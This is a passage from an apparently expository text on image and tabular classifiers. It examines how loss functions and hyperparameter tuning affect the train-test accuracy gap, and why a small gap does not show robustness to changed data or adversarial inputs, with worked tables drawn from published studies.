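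### How a slower loss gets a smaller gap

Suppose someone trains the same network with two losses, and the only difference is that every stage of training takes twice as many epochs with loss B as with loss A. The figures are invented, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Epoch | Loss A: training | Loss A: test | Gap | Loss B: training | Loss B: test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 76% | 4 | 68% | 66% | 2 |
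| 20 | 90% | 82% | 8 | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| 40 | 98% | 86% | 12 | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 80 | 100% | 87% | 13 | 98% | 86% | 12 |
| 160 | 100% | 87% | 13 | 100% | 87% | 13 |

Loss B slows training but doesn't change the gap at a given training accuracy. At epoch 40, the gap is 12 points with loss A and 8 points with loss B, but the network trained with loss B classifies only 90% of its training images correctly at that point. The network trained with loss A had the same training accuracy at epoch 20, and its gap was also 8 points. Stopping at epoch 40 lowers the test accuracy of the network trained with loss B by 4 points.

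Test accuracy doesn't always show when a loss has a smaller gap only because it trains more slowly. If many training labels are wrong, test accuracy may peak and then fall as the network memorises them. At a fixed epoch, the slower loss can then have both a smaller gap and a higher test accuracy, although the faster loss would have done just as well with fewer epochs.

Networks train faster with some commonly used losses than with others. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports that training and test error both fall faster with label smoothing than with ordinary cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin's ResNet-50 took more steps to train with square loss than with cross-entropy.

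### Learning rate and weight decay

Multiplying a loss by a constant $a$ doesn't change which predictions it favours, but it does change training. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, one step of gradient descent is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(a\nabla L + \lambda w) = w - \eta a\Big(\nabla L + \frac{\lambda}{a}\,w\Big).$$

This is a step on the original loss with learning rate $\eta a$ and weight decay $\lambda/a$. Dividing the loss by ten is therefore the same as dividing the learning rate by ten and multiplying the weight decay by ten.

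Losses can differ by a constant factor just because of convention. Some programs sum the squared errors over the classes, and others average them. At the start of training on CIFAR-10, when all logits are near zero, the gradient on the labelled logit has size 2 with the sum, 0.2 with the average and 0.9 with cross-entropy. A learning rate that suits cross-entropy may therefore be too high for the summed square loss and too low for the averaged one. Adam largely cancels constant factors because it divides each gradient by its recent size, but losses also differ in how their gradients change during training.

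In most layers of a network that uses batch normalisation, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged. Brigato and Mougiakakou (2023), in *No Data Augmentation?*, point out that weight decay then raises the effective learning rate by shortening the weights, rather than limiting what the network can express. Halving the length of the weights doubles the gradient, and a step of any given length turns them about twice as far, so each update turns them about four times as far. Gradient steps lengthen the weights again, by an amount that depends on the loss.

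A weight decay that works well with cross-entropy may therefore work poorly with another loss. The best choice also depends on the data. In tests on ten datasets, Opperman and colleagues found that penalty terms improved performance only on numerical data, not on images.

### The cosine loss on small datasets

The cosine loss shows how much tuning can matter. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Deep Learning on Small Datasets without Pre-Training using Cosine Loss*, proposed it for datasets with fewer than about 100 training images per class. It depends only on the direction of the vector of logits:

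$$\ell_{\cos}(z,y) = 1 - \frac{z_y}{\lVert z\rVert_2}.$$

For the cat picture with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the logit vector has length $\sqrt5$ and the loss is 0.11. As with harmonic loss, the network can't lower this loss by scaling up its outputs. The loss never exceeds 2, and it equals half the square loss computed on the logits after scaling them to length 1.

Barz and Denzler trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on five small image sets and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. The table shows test accuracy.

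| Data | Typical training images per class | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 30 | 51.9% | 55.5% | 67.6% |
| NAB (bird species) | 44 | 59.4% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 42 | 78.2% | 78.1% | 84.3% |
| Flowers-102 | 20 | 67.3% | 66.8% | 71.1% |
| MIT Indoor Scenes | 80 | 44.3% | 38.7% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 77.0% | 77.5% | 75.3% |

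On subsets of CIFAR-100, cross-entropy overtook the cosine loss at 150 to 200 images per class. Barz and Denzler attributed the cosine loss's advantage on small datasets mainly to scaling the logits to a fixed length, which they considered strong protection against overfitting.

Barz and Denzler chose the best of eight maximum learning rates for each loss and reported the best accuracy at any epoch, because overfitting began at different times. Two years later, however, they co-wrote a study that listed their own paper among those with insufficiently tuned baselines. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared cross-entropy with eight specialised methods on six datasets. For each method and dataset, an automated search tried 100 or 250 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and any settings specific to the method. The researchers then trained the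 best combination ten times. The table shows test accuracy, averaged over the classes.

| Data | Training images | Cross-entropy | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, subset | 50,000 | 45.0% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10, subset, tested on ciFAIR-10 | 500 | 58.2% | 52.4% |
| CUB | 5,994 | 71.4% | 66.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 500 | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 560 | 67.2% | 62.4% |
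| CLaMM (medieval handwriting) | 600 | 75.3% | 68.9% |

After tuning, cross-entropy was better on all six datasets. Learning rate and weight decay made a large difference. On the 500 CIFAR-10 images, a common default learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001 gave an accuracy of about 46%, 12 points below the best combination. The best weight decay for cross-entropy varied from 0.0004 to 0.018 across the datasets, so tuning only the learning rate would have missed much of the improvement.

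*Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), a larger follow-up by the same researchers, compares its CUB results with the earlier ones. Test accuracy rose from 51.9% to 70.8% with cross-entropy and fell from 67.6% to 66.9% with the cosine loss. The newer experiments used smaller images, which if anything should have lowered accuracy. The original 16-point advantage of the cosine loss therefore seems to come from poor settings for cross-entropy. If the cross-entropy networks fitted all their training labels in both experiments, better settings reduced the gap between their training and test accuracy by about 19 points without a change of loss function.

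Some specialised methods still beat cross-entropy after tuning. One is OLÉ, a loss that pushes the features of different classes towards perpendicular directions. In the follow-up, it scored 74.3% on the medieval handwriting, compared with 70.2% for cross-entropy. Harmonic Networks did best on all five datasets, but they change the network's filters rather than its loss.

#### Improving cross-entropy without changing it

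Brigato and Mougiakakou later raised accuracy on ciFAIR-10 to 66.5%, again with plain cross-entropy and only 500 training images. They used a Wide ResNet and made these changes one after another:

| Change | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smallest network, settings chosen on validation images | 53.3% |
| Better choice of learning rate and weight decay | 56.9% |
| No momentum | 58.1% |
| Network 3 times as wide | 62.8% |
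| Network 10 times as wide | 65.2% |
| 3 times as many training steps | 65.9% |
| Network 22 times as wide | 66.5% |

Better choices of learning rate and weight decay contributed 3.6 of the 13.2 points, and most of the rest came from wider networks. But the gain from width depended on tuning. With weight decay fixed at a very low value, the widest network was only about 3 points better than the smallest, compared with 7 points when weight decay was tuned too. A narrow hyperparameter search can similarly hide or exaggerate a difference between losses.

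Tuning is also unreliable with so little data. About 200 of the 500 images were used for validation, so each validation accuracy near 50% had a standard error of 3.5 points. The combination of learning rate and weight decay with the best validation accuracy scored 53.3% on the test set, while one with the same learning rate and about a third of the weight decay scored 59.8%. Brigato and Mougiakakou therefore chose settings without validation images. Among the networks that fitted every training label, they picked the one with the smallest weights after the first epoch, which tended to have a low test loss.

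### When different losses give the same classifier

Theory suggests that the choice of loss should matter little under some conditions. In *Are All Losses Created Equal*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) studied features, the outputs of the last hidden layer. Earlier work had found a pattern called neural collapse: when a large network trains long enough, the features of all training images in a class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart and as far apart as possible. With three classes, the points form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron.

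Zhou and colleagues show that several losses lead to the same pattern. The argument starts from the average lead of the labelled class, $\bar m = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}(z_y - z_k)$. Cross-entropy has a lower bound that depends only on this average:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(z,y) \ge \log\big(1+(K-1)e^{-\bar m}\big).$$

The two sides are equal only if all the wrong classes have the same logit. Label smoothing has a similar bound, and so does focal loss, $-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. When the size of the weights and features is penalized, the symmetrical arrangement achieves any given lead with the smallest penalty. The losses therefore differ only in how large a lead they produce, which affects the network's confidence but not its predictions on the training images. Other researchers had already proved a similar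 result for square loss.

The proof assumes equally large classes and more features than classes. It also treats each image's features as numbers that training can set freely. The images themselves play no role, so the result would be the same with random labels. The proof therefore can't guarantee equal accuracy on new images, which Zhou and colleagues tested by experiment.

Zhou and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and square loss, using three seeds for each. In the narrowest networks, trained for 100 epochs, the best and worst losses differed by 1.04 points of test accuracy. In the widest networks, trained for 800 epochs, they differed by 0.36 points. Training accuracy there reached 100% with every loss, so the gap between training and test accuracy was nearly the same for all four. The researchers conclude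 that when one of these losses does better, it is because training has not reached the solution that all four share.

#### An exact case in linear models

For some linear classifiers, different losses give exactly the same result. Let the labels $y_i$ be +1 or −1. As noted earlier, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, which solves

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

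If an exact fit exists, gradient descent on the square loss, starting from zero, instead solves

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i = 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

A training example is a support vector if it lies exactly on the margin, with $y_i\,w\cdot x_i = 1$ in the maximum-margin solution. If every example is a support vector, the two problems have the same solution. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) proves that this happens with high probability when the features are Gaussian and sufficiently outnumber the training examples. The same holds for the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)$. Intuitively, random vectors in a very high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so fitting one example hardly helps fit another, and none ends up far beyond the margin.

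#### Why small networks may differ

Small convolutional networks often fail to meet these conditions. When a network can't fit all its training images, the loss influences which ones it gets wrong. Cross-entropy gives confident mistakes the largest gradients, whereas mean absolute error gives them almost none, so the two losses can produce quite different classifiers.

A small network may also have too few features to reach the symmetrical arrangement. Placing 100 points equally far apart takes 99 dimensions, so a network with 64 features in its last hidden layer can't do it for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In a linear model with few features, many examples lie well beyond the margin. The square loss penalizes them for overshooting their targets, while cross-entropy barely penalizes them.

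Short training has a similar effect in networks of any size. The theory also doesn't cover every loss. Zhou and colleagues studied four losses, and the cosine loss isn't one of them. Even after tuning, it was about 6 points behind cross-entropy on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

### Rescaling the outputs

Test accuracy can also change a lot when the loss stays the same and the network fits nearly all its training labels. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, multiplied a network's logits by a constant $c$ before computing cross-entropy, and divided the learning rate by $c$ to compensate. They trained several standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without momentum, weight decay or augmentation. For each multiplier, they tried a range of learning rates and kept only the settings in which all three seeds exceeded 99% training accuracy.

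In one network on CIFAR-100, the best test accuracy was 53.6% with the usual multiplier, $c = 1$, and 59.8% with $c = 1/16$. The gap therefore shrank from roughly 46 points to 40. Much smaller multipliers lowered test accuracy again. Both percentages are the highest over all epochs and learning rates, so they are somewhat optimistic, but they were selected in the same way.

Multiplying the network's outputs by $c = 1/16$ before the softmax is equivalent to using a softmax temperature of 16. Unlike temperature scaling after training, this affects which weights the network learns. In a two-class task, 99% confidence requires the scaled outputs to differ by 4.6. With $c = 1/16$, the unscaled outputs must differ by 74, so the weights have to move much further from their starting values and the features change more. With a large multiplier, small changes to the weights are enough, and the features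 stay close to their random starting point.

Yeom and colleagues use a theory of two-layer networks to explain the best multiplier as a compromise between two sources of error. If $c$ is too large, the learned direction is only loosely determined and the network overfits. If $c$ is too small, the weights line up too closely with the average training example of each class, which in a finite sample differs from the true average. In a five-layer convolutional network, the best multiplier changed with the network's width and the size of the training set, so a value that works in one experiment may not work in another.

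Some changes of loss are partly changes of output scale in disguise. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used a square loss with a target of 15 instead of 1 for the labelled class. For any target $M$,

$$\sum_{k}\big(z_k - M\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)^2 = M^2\sum_{k}\Big(\frac{z_k}{M} - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\Big)^2.$$

This is the ordinary square loss with an output multiplier of $1/M$ and a loss $M^2$ times as large. If it beats cross-entropy at $c = 1$, the multiplier may be the reason, and cross-entropy might do as well with its own multiplier.

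### A protocol for comparing losses

The following procedure would separate the effect of a new loss from most of these other influences. The numbers are for a comparison with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10.

1. Set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation, and don't use the test set until the last step.
2. Use the same network, optimiser and augmentation for both losses. Run 100 trials with each loss, varying the learning rate, the weight decay, the output multiplier and any parameters of the loss itself. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, widen the range.
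3. For each loss, take the settings with the highest validation accuracy and train the network with ten new seeds.
4. Repeat this for several training lengths, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 epochs, and recompute training accuracy in evaluation mode at the end of each run.
5. Compare the losses at matched training accuracy, for example where both reach 95% and where both reach 100%. Report training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap together, with their spread across seeds.

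Each loss should get the same number of trials because a longer search finds better settings. If the accuracies of randomly chosen settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 100 trials is on average about 2 points better than the best of 10. Even a new loss with extra parameters should not get more trials, since part of its advantage could then come from the longer search.

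Separate runs of different lengths are better than intermediate epochs of one long run. Learning rates usually fall during training, so a network halfway through a long run is still training at a high learning rate and may do worse than one that has finished a shorter run.

When two networks have the same training accuracy, the one with the smaller gap is the better classifier. If the network trained with the new loss never reaches the training accuracy of the one trained with cross-entropy, they can be ranked only by test accuracy. A difference comes from the speed of training if it appears after equal numbers of epochs but not at matched training accuracy, as in the invented example. If a difference disappears with tuning, as the cosine loss's advantage on CUB did, the settings caused it.

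## Why a small gap does not show robustness to changed data

People who deploy a classifier usually want it to stay accurate on different data, such as photographs from another camera or patients at another hospital. Researchers call this robustness, and a classifier can be robust to one kind of change but not to another. A small gap between training and test accuracy is not evidence of robustness, because both accuracies are measured on data from the same source. Even a careful comparison of losses on CIFAR-10 has this limitation.

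Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution behind the training and test sets and $\mathcal{D}'$ the distribution of the changed data. The difference between error on the changed data and training error has two parts:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}'}(h) - L_S(h) = \big(L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)\big) + \big(L_{\mathcal{D}'}(h) - L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)\big).$$

The first part is the population gap, which the accuracy gap estimates, and the second is the effect of the change. The accuracy gap is calculated without any examples from $\mathcal{D}'$, so a gap of any size is compatible with a large effect or with none. Any conclusion about $\mathcal{D}'$ also requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related.

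One possible premise for inferring robustness is that the original and changed data distributions are close together. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A correct classification is one such event, so a classifier's accuracy can't differ between the distributions by more than this distance. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that bounds of this type allow accuracy to vary widely unless the distance is small.

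### A classifier that uses the background

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier trained on these photographs could learn to call any animal on grass a cow. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, meaning a relationship that helps on the training distribution but can fail elsewhere.

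Suppose that half the images show cows and half show camels, and that 95% of the animals in both the training set and the test set have their usual background, which is green for cows and sand for camels. One classifier uses only the background colour. Another uses only the animal, except that it has memorised the training images it would otherwise get wrong. Someone then swaps green and sand in every test image.

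| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Test accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the colour | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 5% |
| Uses only the animal | 100% | 90% | 10 points | 90% |

The colour classifier, which has no gap, loses 90 points of accuracy after the swap, while the classifier with a 10-point gap loses none. Choosing by test accuracy would also have selected the wrong classifier. The share of animals on their usual background drops from 95% to 5%, so the total variation distance is 0.9. The bound therefore allows accuracy to change by up to 90 points, which is as much as the colour classifier loses.

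Background sounds can mislead audio classifiers in a similar way. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested methods that learn to recognise each class of sound from one or five examples. Accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the class, and fell further when the researchers made the backgrounds more misleading.

### New images for CIFAR-10

Even an unintended change in the data can lower accuracy by several points. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to collect a second CIFAR-10 test set from the same distribution as the first. CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, which contains 80 million small pictures sorted by keyword. The researchers found the 25 most common keywords for each class and picked new pictures for them in the same proportions. One researcher selected candidates using the original labelling instructions, and another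 removed unclear ones. The team also removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 images, and ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

The result, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images. The table shows accuracies from the follow-up study by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

| Classifier | Original test set | New test set | Drop | Increase in error |
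|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 2.8 times |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 points | 2.5 times |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points | 2.3 times |
| Cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 points | 2.0 times |
| Random features, not a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 1.9 times |

If the Wide ResNet fitted all its training labels, its accuracy gap is 4.1 points on the original test set and 10.3 points on the new one. Sampling error can't explain this difference, since the standard error on 2,000 images is about 0.8 points at 85% accuracy. Repeated use of the original test set is also an unlikely cause, because later networks had more opportunity to benefit from it and so should have lost more accuracy on the new images, but they lost less. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder. In a similar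 experiment on ImageNet, they recovered almost exactly the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest of their new images.

The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. New accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a classifier that scored one point higher than another on the old test set scored about 1.7 points higher on the new one. The better networks lost fewer points, but their error rates grew by a larger factor, so whether they are also more robust to this change depends on the measure.

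### Corrupted images

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet images, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. They used the corrupted images to test networks trained only on clean ones.

ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of the clean images and, calculated from the reported figures, about 61% of the corrupted ones. The older AlexNet misclassified 43.5% and about 79%. Corruption therefore raised ResNet-50's error by 37 percentage points, compared with 35 for AlexNet. Years of progress had made ResNet-50 far more accurate on both kinds of image but had not reduced the accuracy lost to corruption.

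The damage also depended on the type of corruption. ResNet-50's error was about 32% on brightened images and 77% on images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with random colours. A single accuracy gap can't reflect such differences. Accuracy on clean images was an imperfect guide too. DenseNet-121 had a higher error than ResNet-50 on clean images, at 25.6%, but a lower error on corrupted images when measured relative to AlexNet's.

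### Rare groups of images

Some kinds of image also often become more or less common when the data changes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds, which is much like the cow and camel example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The researchers also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the smallest group was blond men.

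They measured accuracy separately in each group and reported the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. It shows how well the classifier would do where, for instance, most waterbirds are on land. The average test accuracies for Waterbirds weight each group by its share of the training set, so the gap compares training and test accuracy on the same mixture of groups.

Sagawa and colleagues trained each network either on the average loss, as usual, or on the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

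$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for a group and $n_g$ for its number of training images. They combined both objectives with standard and with very strong weight decay.

| Data | Objective | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average loss | Standard | 100.0% | 97.3% | 2.7 | 60.0% |
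| Waterbirds | Average loss | Strong | 97.6% | 95.7% | 1.9 | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group loss | Strong | 99.1% | 96.6% | 2.5 | 84.6% |
| CelebA | Average loss | Standard | 100.0% | 94.8% | 5.2 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Average loss | Strong | 95.7% | 95.8% | −0.1 | 37.8% |
| CelebA | Worst-group loss | Strong | 95.0% | 93.5% | 1.5 | 86.7% |

With the average loss, strong weight decay shrank the gap on both datasets but lowered worst-group accuracy, by almost 39 points on Waterbirds. On CelebA it even raised average test accuracy by a point, so neither the gap nor average test accuracy reflected the worst-group drop. Strong weight decay prevents the network from fitting every training image, and mistakes in rare groups add little to the average loss. Misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land would lower training accuracy by only 1.2 points.

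Measuring the gap within the worst group would not have helped. On Waterbirds, that group's training accuracy was 100% and its test accuracy 60.0% with standard weight decay, and strong weight decay lowered them to 35.7% and 21.3%. The gap shrank from 40 points to 14 because the network no longer fitted the group's training images.

The worst-group loss helped more when strong weight decay kept the network from fitting every label. With standard weight decay, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. A network that fits every label has a training loss close to zero in every group, so the worst-group loss can improve little. With strong weight decay, the choice of objective greatly affected performance on changed data for both datasets, although it changed average test accuracy by only about 1 to 2 points.

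The problem remains in recent work. In Kumar (2026), *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on Waterbirds. Kumar raised it to 80.8% without knowing which group any image belonged to, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. After training, the method applies a fixed perturbation to each training image and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions change much more often for images that break the spurious correlation, because the network has fitted them individually instead of with a shared rule. Kumar then trained again, giving the images whose predictions changed more influence.

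Checking a network's accuracy on rare groups requires enough images of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that average accuracy across groups was much higher on validation data than on test data when the validation set contained very few minority images. With only two such images, a network can get both right by chance, and a long search over settings is likely to produce a network that does.

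### Networks that differ only in their random seed

In the cow and camel example, the background was a better guide than the animal for one of the classifiers. If instead all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, a classifier that uses the background colour and one that uses the animal can both score 100% on the training and test sets. Training may produce either one, depending on the random seed.

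D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that perform about equally well on held-out data. These classifiers may behave very differently on changed data. To check for this, the researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, differing only in their random seeds, and tested them on altered images, including images with some of the corruptions above at the highest severity.

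| Images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Low or high contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The networks were trained with the same procedure and had almost the same test accuracy on ordinary images, so the gaps between their training and test accuracy were probably almost the same too. On pixelated images, however, a network one standard deviation above the mean scored 22%, and one a standard deviation below scored 17%. Most of this spread must come from real differences between the networks, because all of them were tested on the same 50,000 images, for which the sampling error is only about 0.2 points. Accuracy on ordinary images was at best weakly correlated with accuracy on the corrupted ones.

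The effect also occurs without artificial corruptions. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random starting weights of the final training stage. The networks' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set.

### Predicting grades at another school

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, compared an ordinary train-test gap with the effect of a change in the data. They audited seven public datasets that researchers use to predict students' results, and measured performance with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

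For each dataset, they first split the students at random 100 times, using 80% for training. They then trained without one whole group, such as a school or a course, and tested on that group. The table shows three datasets with very different results for linear regression.

| Dataset | Students | Train-test gap in $R^2$ | Test $R^2$, random split | Test $R^2$, new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD (online courses) | 32,593 | 0.008 | 0.471 | 0.410 |
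| UCI Student (two schools) | 649 | 0.105 | 0.242 | −0.097 |
| Higher Ed (nine courses) | 145 | 0.552 | 0.041 | −8.79 |

On UCI Student, $R^2$ was 0.347 on the training students and 0.105 lower on new students at the same schools. It fell by another 0.339 when the model was tested on a school it had not trained on, making its predictions worse than predicting the average grade. Ma and Zhang conclude that ordinary overfitting does not explain this failure. Part of the drop could come from having less training data, because a random split leaves about 519 students for training, while training on one school leaves only 423 or 226. But ridge regression, which penalises large weights, did no better at a new school, with an $R^2$ of −0.094, and two more flexible methods scored 0.018 and −0.057.

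In these three datasets, a larger gap went with a larger loss on new groups. This only weakly supports using the gap as a warning sign, because Higher Ed is tiny and UCI Student has only two schools to hold out. The gap also doesn't show how large the loss will be. On UCI Student, nobody could have inferred from a gap of 0.105 that the model would be useless at the next school.

### When test accuracy predicts accuracy on changed data

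Miller and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that ordinary test results carry over to changed data. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from nearest neighbours to large networks, and compared accuracy on the original test set with accuracy on changed data. For 1,060 CIFAR-10 classifiers, a straight line through rescaled accuracies explained 99.5% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1. The fits were almost as good for satellite images from later years and for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog.

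The evidence supports using test accuracy, not the gap, to predict accuracy on changed data. Miller and colleagues varied the weight penalties, stopped training at different epochs, and used between 1% and 80% of the training images. All of these usually change the gap a lot, but the networks stayed on the same line relating test accuracy to accuracy on the changed data. At a given test accuracy, the gap would therefore have added little information. Suppose one CIFAR-10 network has a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 93%, and another has 86% and 85%. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts that the first would get about 84% on the new images and the second about 71%, although the gap is 7 points for the first and only 1 point for the second.

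#### Why the accuracies can lie on a line

Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. There are two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, and the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in all $d$ directions. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $u\cdot x$, where $u$ has length 1. Its accuracy is the probability that $y\,u\cdot x$ is positive:

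$$\text{acc}_{\mathcal{D}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The changed data have mean $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and standard deviation $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction. The new accuracy is then

$$\text{acc}_{\mathcal{D}'} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,u\cdot\mu + \beta\,u\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}\right).$$

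In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so $u\cdot\Delta$ is close to zero. This leaves

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\mathcal{D}'}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\mathcal{D}}).$$

With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a test accuracy of 95% falls to about 88%, and 80% falls to about 72%. The formula includes neither training accuracy nor the loss function. In a simulation with 100,000 dimensions, logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy, and ridge regression, which uses the square loss, followed the same line.

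Exceptions are to be expected when the model's assumptions fail. The model assumes that the change weakens all useful features equally and is otherwise unrelated to the classifier. Swapping the background colours in pictures of cows and camels violates this assumption because it reverses one useful feature and leaves the others unchanged. Classifiers that rely more on background colour then lose more accuracy. The assumption also fails when an adversary chooses the change after seeing the classifier.

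#### Where the relation breaks down

Miller and colleagues found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours, where the changed data come from a new hospital. Among networks with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Another was CIFAR-10 with random noise added independently to each pixel, where the line explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real images, the figure rose to 93%, as the model would predict.

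The results for D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks are compatible with a strong linear trend between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on changed data. Such a trend can be very strong across classifiers whose accuracies range over tens of points, yet be no use for ranking networks that differ by a tenth of a point. Comparisons of loss functions often involve differences of less than a point, so a small advantage on the original test set is poor evidence of an advantage on changed data.

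More recent work questions how far the good fits reflect real use. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the fits are an artefact of the choice of test sets. If the changed images keep the spurious correlations of the training images, a classifier that relies on those correlations loses little accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which tested methods for forecasting a network's accuracy on changed data, reports results that fit this argument. The methods failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations between groups and classes, but worked reasonably well on groups without them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the separate problem that standard tests may be too easy for CLIP, a network pretrained on a vast collection of images, possibly because that collection included similar images.

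A good fit can also hide failures within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the changed data for subsets on which higher original accuracy no longer went with higher new accuracy. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and the images in them shared recognisable features. A search for exceptions will tend to find some, so the subsets don't show how often a deployed classifier would meet such data. But they can be large. MIT EECS's account of the work, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes chest X-ray classifiers that were among the best at one hospital and did well on average at a second. Some of them were the worst on up to 75% of the second hospital's patients.

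## Why a small gap does not show adversarial robustness

A classifier that performs well on images from new cameras or foggy pictures can still fail when someone alters its inputs on purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, designed to make the classifier get it wrong. People often cannot see the change, or mistake it for slight noise. We cannot rely on the straight-line relation between test accuracy and accuracy on changed data here, because an adversary chooses the change to fool that particular classifier.

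### Robust accuracy and the robust gap

Without a size limit, an adversary could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Many studies therefore allow each pixel value to change by at most $\varepsilon$, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every allowed change:

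$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x')=y_i \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\big],$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The robust gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, with the same limit for both.

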